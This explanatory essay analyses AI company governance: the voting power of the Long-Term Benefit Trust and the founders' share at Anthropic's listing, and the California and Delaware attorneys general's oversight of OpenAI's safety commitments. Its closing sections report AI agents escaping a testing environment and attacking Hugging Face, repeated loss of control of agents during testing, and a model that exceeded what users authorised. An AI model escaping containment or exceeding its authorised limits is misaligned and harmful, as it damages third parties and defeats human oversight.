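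The October 2024 version of the same policy required executives to share their decisions on whether a model's safeguards were adequate with the board and the Trust before going ahead. It also required the board to consult the Trust before changing the policy. Neither rule let the trustees block the executives' decisions or the board's changes.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026. According to *The Filing*, a personal post from June 2026 on a website for programmers, the trustees can now request an outside review of the company's risk reports, which assess the dangers its models pose. They can also approve the choice of reviewers, and they receive regular safety briefings. A personal post is weak evidence of a legal right, but if it is correct, the power to approve reviewers could be valuable because the trustees would otherwise depend on Anthropic's own staff for technical judgements.

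The trustees are unlikely to have time to make those judgements themselves. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026, he was also president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a large research institute, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. His background is in law and public policy.

CIOL also describes the Trust as an adviser to Anthropic's leaders on the benefits and risks of AI. The trustees reportedly advised on the limited release of Claude Mythos, one of the company's most capable models. It is hard to tell how much such advice matters, since the executives might have limited the release anyway. A clearer test would be a case where the trustees advised against something the executives wanted to do.

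### Share classes at the November 2026 listing

Anthropic's structure changed while it prepared to sell shares to the public. It submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and published a version on 26 October. It began presenting the offer to investors on 10 November, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*, and its shares started trading on 19 November. Descriptions written before that autumn generally leave out the founders' special share, which now carries most of the votes on general matters.

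The table below combines the accounts of the prospectus by NDTV Profit, thezvi and Libnanews.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other stockholders | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon, and a public benefit fund | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
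| T | The Trust, which has one share | Electing and removing the directors in four of the seven seats, and generally nothing else | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven co-founders, which has one share | General matters, including the other three directors, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |

Shareholders fill the three seats that do not belong to the Trust by a general vote, and the Class F share is enough to win it. Public investors therefore cannot elect any director the founders oppose. In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic gave its later investors their own seat.

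Class N lets a large partner own part of Anthropic without gaining influence over it. If the partner sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares and gain votes. The number of Class E votes an employee has depends almost entirely on how many shares she has pledged to charity, according to thezvi. Class E disappears when the Class F share does.

The Class F share does not carry a fixed number of votes. If the Class A shares have A votes between them, the Class F share has F votes, where

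F / (F + A) = 0.501, so F = (0.501 / 0.499) × A, or about 1.004 × A.

With 7 billion Class A shares, for example, the Class F share would have about 7.03 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would gain slightly more than a billion votes. For as long as the Class F share exists, this formula prevents its holder from losing control when Anthropic issues new shares, as founders of other companies often do when they sell shares to raise money.

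### How the founders vote

Each of the seven members of Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four members can usually decide, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not control the share alone. Some decisions need more than a simple majority. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no vote.

If the members cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, provided enough Class A votes are present. For instance, if Class A stockholders vote 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal, the Class F votes split the same way, so the proposal gets 60% of all the votes, as it would if the Class F share did not exist. Legal 500's newsletter predicts that investors' advisers will ask about this rule first, and notes that it lets the public stockholders decide.

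A vote will rarely end in deadlock while there are seven members, because if all seven vote yes or no, one side must have at least four votes. A deadlock becomes more likely if some members abstain, or if one leaves, since the remaining six could divide equally.

The founders would also have considerable influence over a vote that followed the Class A shares. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each was to hold about 3.2% of Class A after the listing, or roughly 22% for all seven. These holdings give them about 11% of the total vote on general matters. Adding the Class F share brings this to about 61% if they all vote the same way, but the rules allow each founder to vote his or her own Class A shares differently from the Class F share.

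The founders' economic stake could shrink greatly without affecting the Class F share. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A founder can also give away a share and keep its vote. For example, Dario Amodei can vote about 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend how the money is spent. The pledge may reduce the founders' temptation to put profit before safety, but they could then control general votes while bearing little of the financial cost of a bad decision.

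### Why the founders' share divides opinion

The June draft contained no founders' share, according to a Legal 500 comparison of all seven drafts. The Trust's power to elect most of the board was then the main control on the company. Anthropic had added this share, Class F, by 28 September, when Reuters reported on a copy of the filing. With the same Class A holdings but no Class F share, the founders would have had roughly 22% of the general vote.

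One reading is that the new Class F share gives the mission more protection from investors. In the June draft, the Trust would have elected most of the board, but public stockholders could have outvoted the founders on the remaining seats and on any other question put to a general vote. A hostile investor could have tried to win those seats or gather support for a takeover. The Class F share makes both much harder. According to UA.News, Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that the share could discourage unwanted mergers and attempts to remove directors.

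In the filing, Anthropic described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Legal 500's newsletter describes control as "constrained twice", because the Trust picks most of the board and the founders control the stockholder vote. The Straits Times noted that seven founders share their power at Anthropic, whereas Elon Musk holds it personally at SpaceX.

On the other reading, the founders have become a second power beside the Trust. The Trust exists partly to oversee management, and the founders are a large part of management. All seven work at Anthropic, and the six who work under the seventh, Dario Amodei, may be reluctant to vote against him. thezvi expects the founders to largely run the company for as long as they have the Class F share, and believes they could overrule the Trust with the employees' help. Anthropic also warned investors that the interests of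 the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders might differ from those of other stockholders.

The better reading depends on who is in dispute. The trustees and founders would probably be on the same side against an outside investor, and the Class F share strengthens that side. If the trustees and founders disagree with each other, the share strengthens only the founders. It gives them no vote on the Trust's four directors, but it lets them choose the other three, who need only one of the four to vote with them for a majority.

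It also lets the founders block the trustees. If the trustees wanted a stronger safety clause in the certificate, their directors could propose it, but the founders could defeat it in the stockholder vote. The trustees' directors could also refuse to propose an amendment that the founders wanted, since only the board can start one. To block an amendment, however, the trustees need all four of their directors to stay united, while the founders need only four of their seven members to agree.

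## Who can amend or end Anthropic's trust?

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of Anthropic's directors, but how secure this power is depends on the rules for taking it away. In 2023 Anthropic decided to let a large enough group of stockholders change the Trust against the trustees' wishes. It has since rearranged its share classes, which changed who could form such a group.

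### The routes announced in 2023

Morley and colleagues described three ways to make a change that could materially alter the Trust or its rights. The trustees could agree on it with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also make the change alone. The same routes applied to the trust agreement, the certificate of incorporation and the main contracts between the Trust and the company, so nobody could get around a strict amendment rule in one document by amending another with a laxer rule.

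The trustees' ability to change the Trust with the directors' agreement had to end at some point. Once the trustees choose most of the board, such an agreement is close to one they make with themselves, and they could use it to enlarge their own powers. The Trust's directors formed a majority by April 2026, so by then the trustees needed the stockholders' agreement to make any material change.

The third route is an override, since it works without the trustees. Morley and colleagues called it "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees' actions. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it expected to make most changes by agreement with the trustees, but wanted the override because the design was experimental.

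The supermajority was to grow over time because the company would have more experience of the arrangement and because the need for commitment would increase as its technology became more powerful. A rising threshold makes sense for flaws that show up early. It works less well if the trustees become the problem later, for example because they stop paying attention or grow too close to management. They are then unlikely to agree to their own removal, and the higher threshold makes it harder to remove them without their agreement.

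### The argument that the Trust is powerless

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could act against stockholders' wishes. The public descriptions mentioned a stockholder supermajority but gave no percentage. If the percentage was low, a few large investors might reach it, and Anthropic had recently raised billions of dollars from Amazon and Google. Stein-Perlman was also puzzled that stockholders could enforce the trust agreement, because the descriptions did not explain what this let them do to the trustees.

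This argument rested on missing evidence, so it gave outsiders a reason to withhold confidence in the Trust but could not show that the Trust was weak. Stein-Perlman then obtained the company's certificate and published his reading of it in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, which supplied the missing percentages. The provisions on the Trust could be changed in either of two ways, and the requirements for both became stricter on a set date.

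| Period | Share of the voting power | Or separate votes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the date | 75% | Majorities of the founders' shares and of the preferred investors' shares |
| After the date | 85% | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, plus votes by groups of investors |

The date is uncertain. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses a language model to check its entries, gives it as November 2024 in one entry and November 2025 in another. Whichever date is right, the stricter rule was in force well before Anthropic filed for its listing.

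These figures resolve much of the original worry. With an 85% threshold, holders of slightly more than 15% of the votes can block a change. Financial Express reports that each of the seven founders held 3.6% or 3.7% of the Class A stock just before the listing. If they had the same share of the vote under the old rule, any five of them could have blocked a change the other stockholders wanted. The separate votes also gave the founders a veto. If all seven held equal amounts, five would have had only 71% of the founders' stock, so six would have had to agree to a change. The count also excluded non-voting preferred stock, so a large partner could buy it without getting closer to an override.

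The rule on enforcement also looks less threatening now that its terms are known. Shareholders must hold 10% of the relevant voting power for a year before they can sue the trustees. This makes suing slow and very expensive for a raider who buys shares because they think safety is costing Anthropic too much money.

Stein-Perlman's argument still partly applies to decisions made by the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes an earlier certificate under which certain decisions, listed in a confidential agreement, needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by the preferred investors. The Trust's directors could not make these decisions alone, because they would have held three of the five seats (60%) on the board Anthropic first planned, and they hold four seats (57%) on a board of seven. Anthropic has since removed the rule from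 the certificate, although loops thinks a private agreement with investors probably still gives their director some powers.

The Trust does not necessarily use the powers it has. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, returned to the subject in 2026 and answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether the Trust really elects a majority of the board. One of its seats fell vacant in May and was still empty when loops wrote on 7 October.

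### An override outside the certificate

Anthropic amended its certificate in September 2026, and loops looked for the override in the new text, but it was not there. One section allowed the Class T share to become ordinary common stock, which would end the Trust's right to elect directors, but only if the Trust and large majorities of several other classes consented. Stein-Perlman had similarly concluded, with some disbelief, that under the earlier version the Class T stock would exist forever unless the Trust agreed to convert it.

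If both readings are right, the failsafe that Anthropic announced had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. Delaware's rules on amending certificates make this plausible, because the Trust's directors could refuse to propose an amendment, and the Trust could veto one as the only holder of Class T stock. A vote of 85% of the other stockholders would then be required in addition to the Trust's consent.

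A trust agreement can get around both obstacles, for instance by requiring the trustees to consent when enough stockholders ask, or by letting those stockholders replace the trustees. This explanation is an inference, and neither Stein-Perlman nor loops claims to have settled the matter. Stein-Perlman noted that two articles of the certificate seemed to conflict and suspected that he had misread one.

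He also read into the certificate a requirement for approval by 75% of the directors. On a board of seven that means six, so two directors loyal to the trustees could have blocked an override that was supposed to work without the trustees.

The Trust could also be weakened without any amendment. The September 2026 certificate let the chief executive break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. While the Trust's fourth seat was empty, the board had three Trust directors and three others, so the chief executive could break a tie against the Trust's directors. The seat stayed empty through the months in which Anthropic added the founders' special share to its plans.

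The Trust had also joined a "Voting Agreement" with other stockholders. loops pointed out that this unpublished contract might limit whom the trustees could elect.

A buyer could also use a merger to replace the certificate, or buy Anthropic's best model and leave the trustees in control of a company without it. The trustees had some protection against this. Anthropic had to notify them before it transferred a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares changed hands, and their directors could then vote against the deal.

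### What the founders and employees can do since the listing

Anthropic filed a version of the trust agreement with its prospectus in late October 2026, and its new share classes took effect when it listed in November. Employees' Class E shares carry votes only on what Financial Express calls "certain limited matters".

These matters include the Trust itself if the founders and employees can together overrule the trustees, as one blogger concluded from the October prospectus. Press accounts of the prospectus do not report how large a vote this requires, how many votes Class E has in it, or whether the two classes vote separately.

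The seven founders have 61.3% of the general vote, counting their Class F share and their own shares, which Financial Express puts at 1.6% of the total vote per founder. Everybody else has 38.7%. If changing the Trust required 85% of the general vote, the founders would be 23.7 points short and would need about 61% of the other votes (23.7 / 38.7). If it required 75%, they would need about 35% of the other votes.

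The table compares these cases with the ordinary decisions. It assumes that all seven directors vote and that the rules of Founder LLC, the founders' joint company, require only a simple majority of its members. As an illustration, the last two rows apply the old certificate's thresholds to the new distribution of votes.

| Decision | Who can force it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the Trust's four directors | The trustees | The trustees |
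| Choosing the other three directors | Four of the seven founders | The same four |
| Amending the certificate without harming any one class | Four directors and four founders together | Four directors, or four founders |
| Changing the Trust with 75% of the general vote | All the founders with 35% of the other votes | Four founders, or 65% of the other votes |
| Changing the Trust with 85% of the general vote | All the founders with 61% of the other votes | Four founders, or 39% of the other votes |

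The founders would need more outside votes to change the Trust if they were divided. If four wanted to change it and three voted their own shares against it, the four would control 56.5% of the votes and need about 74% of the outside votes to reach 85%.

If the rule counts all outstanding votes, an investor who doesn't vote counts as a no, which helps the trustees. If holders of a fifth of the outside votes did not vote, even a united group of founders would need about 77% of the votes cast by the remaining outsiders.

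If the employees' votes instead go into the same pool, Class E would need about 61% of all votes on the question for the founders and employees to reach 85% without any outside investor, and about 35% for them to reach 75%. So if the blogger is right, either Class E has a lot of voting power on this one matter, the threshold is lower than before, or each class consents separately. In that last case, the consent of four founders and a majority of the employees' votes could be enough, and the public stockholders might have no say.

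Outside investors can do very little without the founders under any of these versions. If the Class F share counts, outside investors have less than 39% of the votes. If only Class A shares vote, the seven founders have about 22% of the votes, and five of them can block a proposal that needs 85%. A proposal that needs 75% could pass without the founders only with about 97% of the other Class A votes.

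This is a large change from 2023, when Anthropic described the override as protection for stockholders, and the founders' votes mattered because they were stockholders too. Now the override seems impossible without the founders, even though they are part of the management that the Trust is meant to check.

Requiring the employees' consent may not restrain the founders much. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Anthropic's employees might also side with their chief executive against a board. Tying employees' votes to charitable pledges gives more influence to those with less to gain from the share price, but they still work for the founders.

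### When the founders leave

The founders' control ends when enough of them have left. KSL, which carried Reuters' report on the October filing, describes the Class F share as disappearing once most of the co-founders are "out of the picture". Only continuing founders vote in Founder LLC, so control becomes more concentrated before it ends. A majority takes four votes when there are six or seven members, but only three when there are four or five. If the share ends when the fourth founder leaves, three people could direct more than half of the general vote for a time.

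Once the Class F and Class E shares are gone, Class A holders will have the general vote and elect the three directors the founders used to choose. The Trust will still elect four. The trustees will no longer face a group with a guaranteed majority of the stockholder vote, and may be stronger than at any time since 2023.

At the same moment, the board divides into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. On a board of seven, the groups would have two, two and three directors, with one group up for election each year. Companies used to adopt staggered boards like this mainly to stop hostile takeovers, because a buyer who wins one annual election still faces directors whose terms have not ended. Most large American companies have since returned to electing every director each year, which makes directors more responsive to stockholders. Anthropic may have chosen a staggered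 board because it has long worried that authoritarians could gain control of AI.

Staggered terms add less protection at Anthropic than elsewhere, since public investors could not elect a majority of the board anyway. They mostly slow down anyone trying to take over the three general seats. They could also make it harder for the trustees to remove directors. In Delaware, stockholders can ordinarily remove a director on a staggered board only for cause, such as misconduct, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. If the trustees lost their right to remove directors at will, they might have to wait up to three years to replace one who ignored them.

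What happens to the override matters even more. If it depends on the votes of founders and employees, it may end when their shares do, unless the certificate gives the power to someone else. If the power passed to Class A holders at the old 85% threshold, they could hardly use it, because so many small investors never vote. In either case, changing the Trust would in practice require the trustees' consent.

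The founders may want this if they trust the trustees more than their own successors. It would also make the arrangement hardest to correct just as the people who designed it leave.

Anthropic has also provided for the possible end of the Class T share. According to KSL, the aim stated in the filing is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the share ends, or passes to someone not bound by Anthropic's mission, the directors must still follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

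This fallback is much weaker than the Trust because the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have wide discretion. A new owner of the Class T share could elect four directors who sincerely believed that faster releases would benefit humanity. Those directors could probably drop most of the company's safety tests without breaching their duty.

### Should investors be able to end the Trust?

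The strongest defence of an override comes from two Harvard legal scholars, Fried and Reiter (2026). Their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, examines "mission guardians", who appoint their own successors and can overrule investors to serve a company's purpose. Critics usually complain that guardians do too little, because the company needs money from investors, help from business partners, and the goodwill of its founders and of employees who own shares. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much, because investors cannot dismiss them and nobody can design an incentive that rewards them for benefiting humanity, a goal too open-ended to measure.

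In Fried and Reiter's account, the worst outcome is that guardians harm both investors and their own mission. They believe this happened at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors provoked a long fight with its owner, Unilever, and at OpenAI, where the attempt to dismiss Altman ended with nearly all of the original directors gone. Investors in those two companies had no formal way to remove the guardians, but Anthropic's investors did, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch".

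Fried expects the switch to restrain the trustees even if no one uses it. He told Gioino that trustees who want to keep their positions will back off when investors object strongly enough, so they can push the company in a certain direction but cannot go too far. He added that nobody had yet tested the arrangement.

If Fried is right, future years without an override will show little about whether the trustees are independent. Investors may accept the trustees' decisions, or the trustees may have learned which decisions to avoid.

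One objection to giving investors power over the Trust is that they are among the people it should restrain. They profit from a risky release but bear only a small part of the harm it may do to the public. They will most want to remove the trustees when a lot of money is at stake, which may be exactly when the trustees are right.

Fried and Reiter concede much of this. They write that the switch also reduces the guardians' power to pursue the mission and makes them more likely to do too little. They warn regulators that it would "substantially degrade" the guardians' ability to protect society. Their case for the switch rests mainly on the risk to investors and the idea that powerful guardians can defeat their own purpose.

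A high voting threshold only partly answers the objection. It would stop a single impatient fund, or a narrow majority after a bad quarter. But all Class A holders gain from higher profits, so they might unite more easily to remove trustees who reduce profits than to remove lazy ones. Separate votes by groups with different interests would screen changes better, because a change would need support from each group. The old certificate did this in part by having founders and investors vote separately.

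Fried and Reiter's evidence is also thin. By their own count, only three companies have had guardians of this kind, and the two failures differed in many ways besides lacking a formal override. Fried also served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. In both cases, the guardians' opponents won without an override. Unilever gave its Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream, and OpenAI's employees threatened to resign. This suggests that guardians who lack support will lose with or without a formal override. With one, everybody at least knows in advance how much opposition it takes to overrule the guardians, and the fight may be shorter.

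Fried and Reiter also conclude, more generally, that guardians at one or two companies are unlikely to do society much good. If Anthropic's trustees persuade it to give up a profitable but dangerous product, a rival without guardians can sell the product instead. This argument is persuasive for a product that several companies can build, but less so when one company is well ahead, because a delay then gives regulators and rivals time to prepare. But if the trustees can do little good, a company has less reason to accept the burden of keeping them, which Fried compares to throwing "sand in the gears".

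Anthropic's listing has made part of this debate out of date. Fried and Reiter finished their paper in May 2026, before Anthropic added the founders' share, and Gioino's June headline described the company's mission as one Wall Street could veto. Since November, outside investors have had too few votes to veto it without the founders. Fried's argument that guardians need someone to answer to still applies, but the trustees now seem to answer to the founders and employees, who are both usually listed among the people whose pressure makes guardians do too little.

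The founders may be better judges than investors because they know the technology and have promised most of their wealth to charity. But the power to end the Trust should ideally belong to someone who neither profits from the company's releases nor manages the company, and Anthropic's structure gives no such person that power.

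## Can state attorneys general hold OpenAI to its safety commitments?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, the two states' chief legal officers, oversee OpenAI's safety commitments without owning shares in the company or managing it. They have this role because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. In October 2025 they obtained written commitments before letting the company reorganise. About a year later California sued OpenAI over its safety practices, but under laws that apply to any business.

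### Why a charity answers to an attorney general

A charity has no owners. Its directors hold its assets for the purpose stated in its founding documents and may not hand them to investors or to themselves. They can sell the assets, but must get a fair price and spend the money on the same purpose. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have much more freedom.

A charity's intended beneficiaries are often too large and vague a group to sue the charity themselves, and donors generally lose control of a gift once they make it, so states make a public official responsible for holding charities to their obligations. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

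California's claim rests on OpenAI's presence in the state. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the main agreement with OpenAI, cites a state charity supervision law that covers nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold assets in California.

How far that law applies to a Delaware corporation is debatable, because the law of the state of incorporation usually governs a corporation's internal affairs. The former employees and charities who petitioned California to intervene argued that this rule did not apply. OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter to the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it was complying fully with the law. It later signed the memorandum and agreed that a San Francisco court would settle disputes about it, which removes one obstacle to enforcement.

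### From the first plan to the October 2025 agreements

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. It later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' profits. The nonprofit still controlled the subsidiary, which is how the nonprofit's board was able to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 after news that OpenAI planned to convert to a public benefit corporation (PBC). That December, OpenAI set out a plan under which the nonprofit would own shares in the new company but no longer control it. OpenAI said it needed more flexibility to raise billions for data centres (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Elon Musk, who by then owned a competitor, challenged the plan in court.

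OpenAI gave up this part of the plan in May 2025 and said that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Other pressures probably helped, including Musk's lawsuit and the petition. But the two officials had unusual leverage because either of them could have asked a court to stop a transaction that OpenAI wanted to finish.

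The attorneys general used their review of OpenAI's charitable assets to press for safer products as well as a fair price for those assets. In September 2025, according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, they wrote to OpenAI's board about reports linking chatbot conversations to suicides and reminded it that the reorganisation was "subject to review".

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation, a reorganisation of its share ownership, in late October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. That stake was then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors own the rest.

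Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the reorganisation, counted 20 concessions in the agreements with the two states. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome much better than the original proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The Foundation's control comes from its Class N stock, which carries the sole power to appoint the company's directors. (Anthropic's Class N stock ordinarily carries no votes.) The Foundation holds its 26% stake separately, as common stock. As Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, it could sell the whole stake and still choose the board. Issuing new shares to investors doesn't weaken this power either.

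On paper, the OpenAI Foundation's sole power to appoint directors is greater than the power of Anthropic's trustees, who elect only four of seven directors. The Foundation can also remove directors, but the memorandum doesn't call that power "sole", so someone else may be able to remove them too.

The company needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of change:

- amending its corporate governance guidelines
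- changing its stated mission
- selling the company or its material assets
- issuing more Class N stock
- creating new stock that votes on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares
- changing its certificate of incorporation or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N stock.

The last of these covers changes made through a merger, a common way around such protections.

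A separate rule, which the company had to put in its certificate, requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. A director who votes to release a risky model because a delay would hurt the share price breaks this rule.

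The rule is harder to apply when a director says the mission requires the release, for instance because the revenue will pay for safety research. It also matters who decides what counts as a safety issue. Bracy notes that the certificate does not define the term, and Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI had not publicly explained its interpretation.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can even halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. This is valuable because the company writes those thresholds and could loosen them. The memorandum also calls for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

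The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and is allowed to attend all the company's board and committee meetings. The committee can act on a single model much faster than Anthropic's trustees can.

The attorneys general receive information but have no seat or vote. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires of a PBC.

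The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in the rights of Class N stock. It must give the same notice before either headquarters moves out of California. The 21 days do not start until the notice contains all the material facts, and the Foundation must pay the reasonable cost of any experts the attorney general hires to study the notice. According to Not For Private Gain, Delaware obtained the same notice period for everything except a headquarters move.

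### How the agreement can change or end

The memorandum has no end date and no clause on amendment. It ends only if OpenAI and the attorney general both consent in writing. They can presumably amend it the same way, since they could end it and sign a new one. The text doesn't require a court's approval, a public hearing or Delaware's agreement, so a sympathetic attorney general could release OpenAI from the memorandum just by consenting in writing.

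The promises in the memorandum could end before the memorandum does. The Foundation keeps control of the company only "so long as" it holds Class N stock, and the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up that stock. The Foundation could therefore end its control without breaching this clause.

| Protection | Who can change it | What California's attorney general receives |
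|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's control of the company | The Foundation's board, by giving up its Class N stock | 21 days' notice, if this counts as a change of control or reduces the stock's rights |
| The company's mission | The company's board and stockholders, with the Foundation's approval | 21 days' notice |
| The safety committee's authority | The Foundation's board | Advance notice of material changes, with no set period |
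| The contract that gives the committee its approval right | The company and the Foundation | A prompt copy of material amendments |
| The memorandum itself | OpenAI and the attorney general | A veto |

The rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions is hard to place in this table. The memorandum states that the company's certificate contains the rule, so deleting it would probably be a breach, but the deletion is not on the list of changes that need 21 days' notice.

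Notice gives the attorney general three weeks to persuade the Foundation or go to court, but no veto. If the Foundation's board tried to give up control for less than it was worth, he could argue under charity law that the power to choose OpenAI's directors is a charitable asset and that the board was giving it away. He could make this argument without the memorandum, which would mainly serve to warn him.

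The memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco but sets no penalty. Money would be a poor remedy because the state's loss when a committee isn't consulted is hard to measure. The attorney general would more likely seek an order requiring OpenAI to keep its promises. Such a case would be unprecedented, and a judge might hesitate to decide whether directors gave enough thought to humanity's interests.

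Bonta could also try to reopen the recapitalisation. He agreed not to object provided that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and he reserved all his rights. But investors have since bought shares on the assumption that the new structure is valid, so a court would be reluctant to unwind it. Nobody else can enforce the memorandum, because its terms apply only to the two parties.

### The word "safely"

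In its tax filing for 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". Its filing for 2024 omitted "safely" and described the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published for the agreement's first anniversary, treats this as removing safety from the mission and connects it with the four safety teams OpenAI dissolved over about two years.

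Not For Private Gain, which is also critical of OpenAI, reported in September 2026 that the mission had not publicly changed since the reorganisation, and marked OpenAI as compliant on this point. The two verdicts concern different documents. A charity's tax filing summarises its mission, but its certificate of incorporation sets the purpose its directors must serve.

OpenAI committed to keeping the mission in the nonprofit's certificate unchanged. In October 2025, Jennings's office described that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology. So the missing word probably didn't change anyone's legal duties. It would matter more if OpenAI later used the shorter wording to argue that safety was never part of the purpose.

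### What the safety committee has done

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit against Altman in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He also said that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain. Testimony under oath is stronger evidence than a press release, but the public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the committee had found. It is therefore hard to tell whether the company gave up anything it badly wanted.

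OpenAI's most prominent delay came later, in September 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The statement did not mention the committee. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models until it had additional safeguards (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Both decisions show that the company will sometimes accept a delay, but the committee is not known to have imposed either one.

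The committee's power to halt releases also could not have prevented the most serious incident of the year, because the models involved had not been released. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The committee's remit also covers model development, so it could have asked for tighter controls on testing. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard of the earlier warning signs. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

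Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the capacity for such work. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help them oversee the company. The memorandum requires the company to provide the resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree, so a lack of staff would suggest that the Foundation either hasn't asked for them or doesn't think it needs them.

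The same coalition reviewed 20 commitments. It confirmed that OpenAI was keeping five, including the committee's power to halt releases, and presumed compliance with eight more, often because it had seen no sign of a breach. It called three "potentially noncompliant", including the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

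The anniversary report card judged the same facts more harshly. OpenAI had committed to having a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, and it met that commitment about six weeks before the deadline by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The report card said OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements" for nonprofit control "but not the intent", because the other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards.

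Outsiders can check who sits on a board, but not what was said at a quarterly meeting or what the committee's contract allows. The annual report could fill some of these gaps. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not published its first, which was nearly due.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He then served OpenAI with a subpoena for information about "cybersecurity incidents and risks" more widely, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November 2026 he sued both the Foundation and the company.

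The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards, misleading the public about its precautions, and obstructing the investigation. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

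If that is true, the regular meetings did not give Bonta's office the information it wanted. The memorandum promises "timely information" about OpenAI's operations but doesn't mention security incidents, and the office had to use its ordinary power to demand documents. OpenAI disputes this. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesperson said that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general, and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

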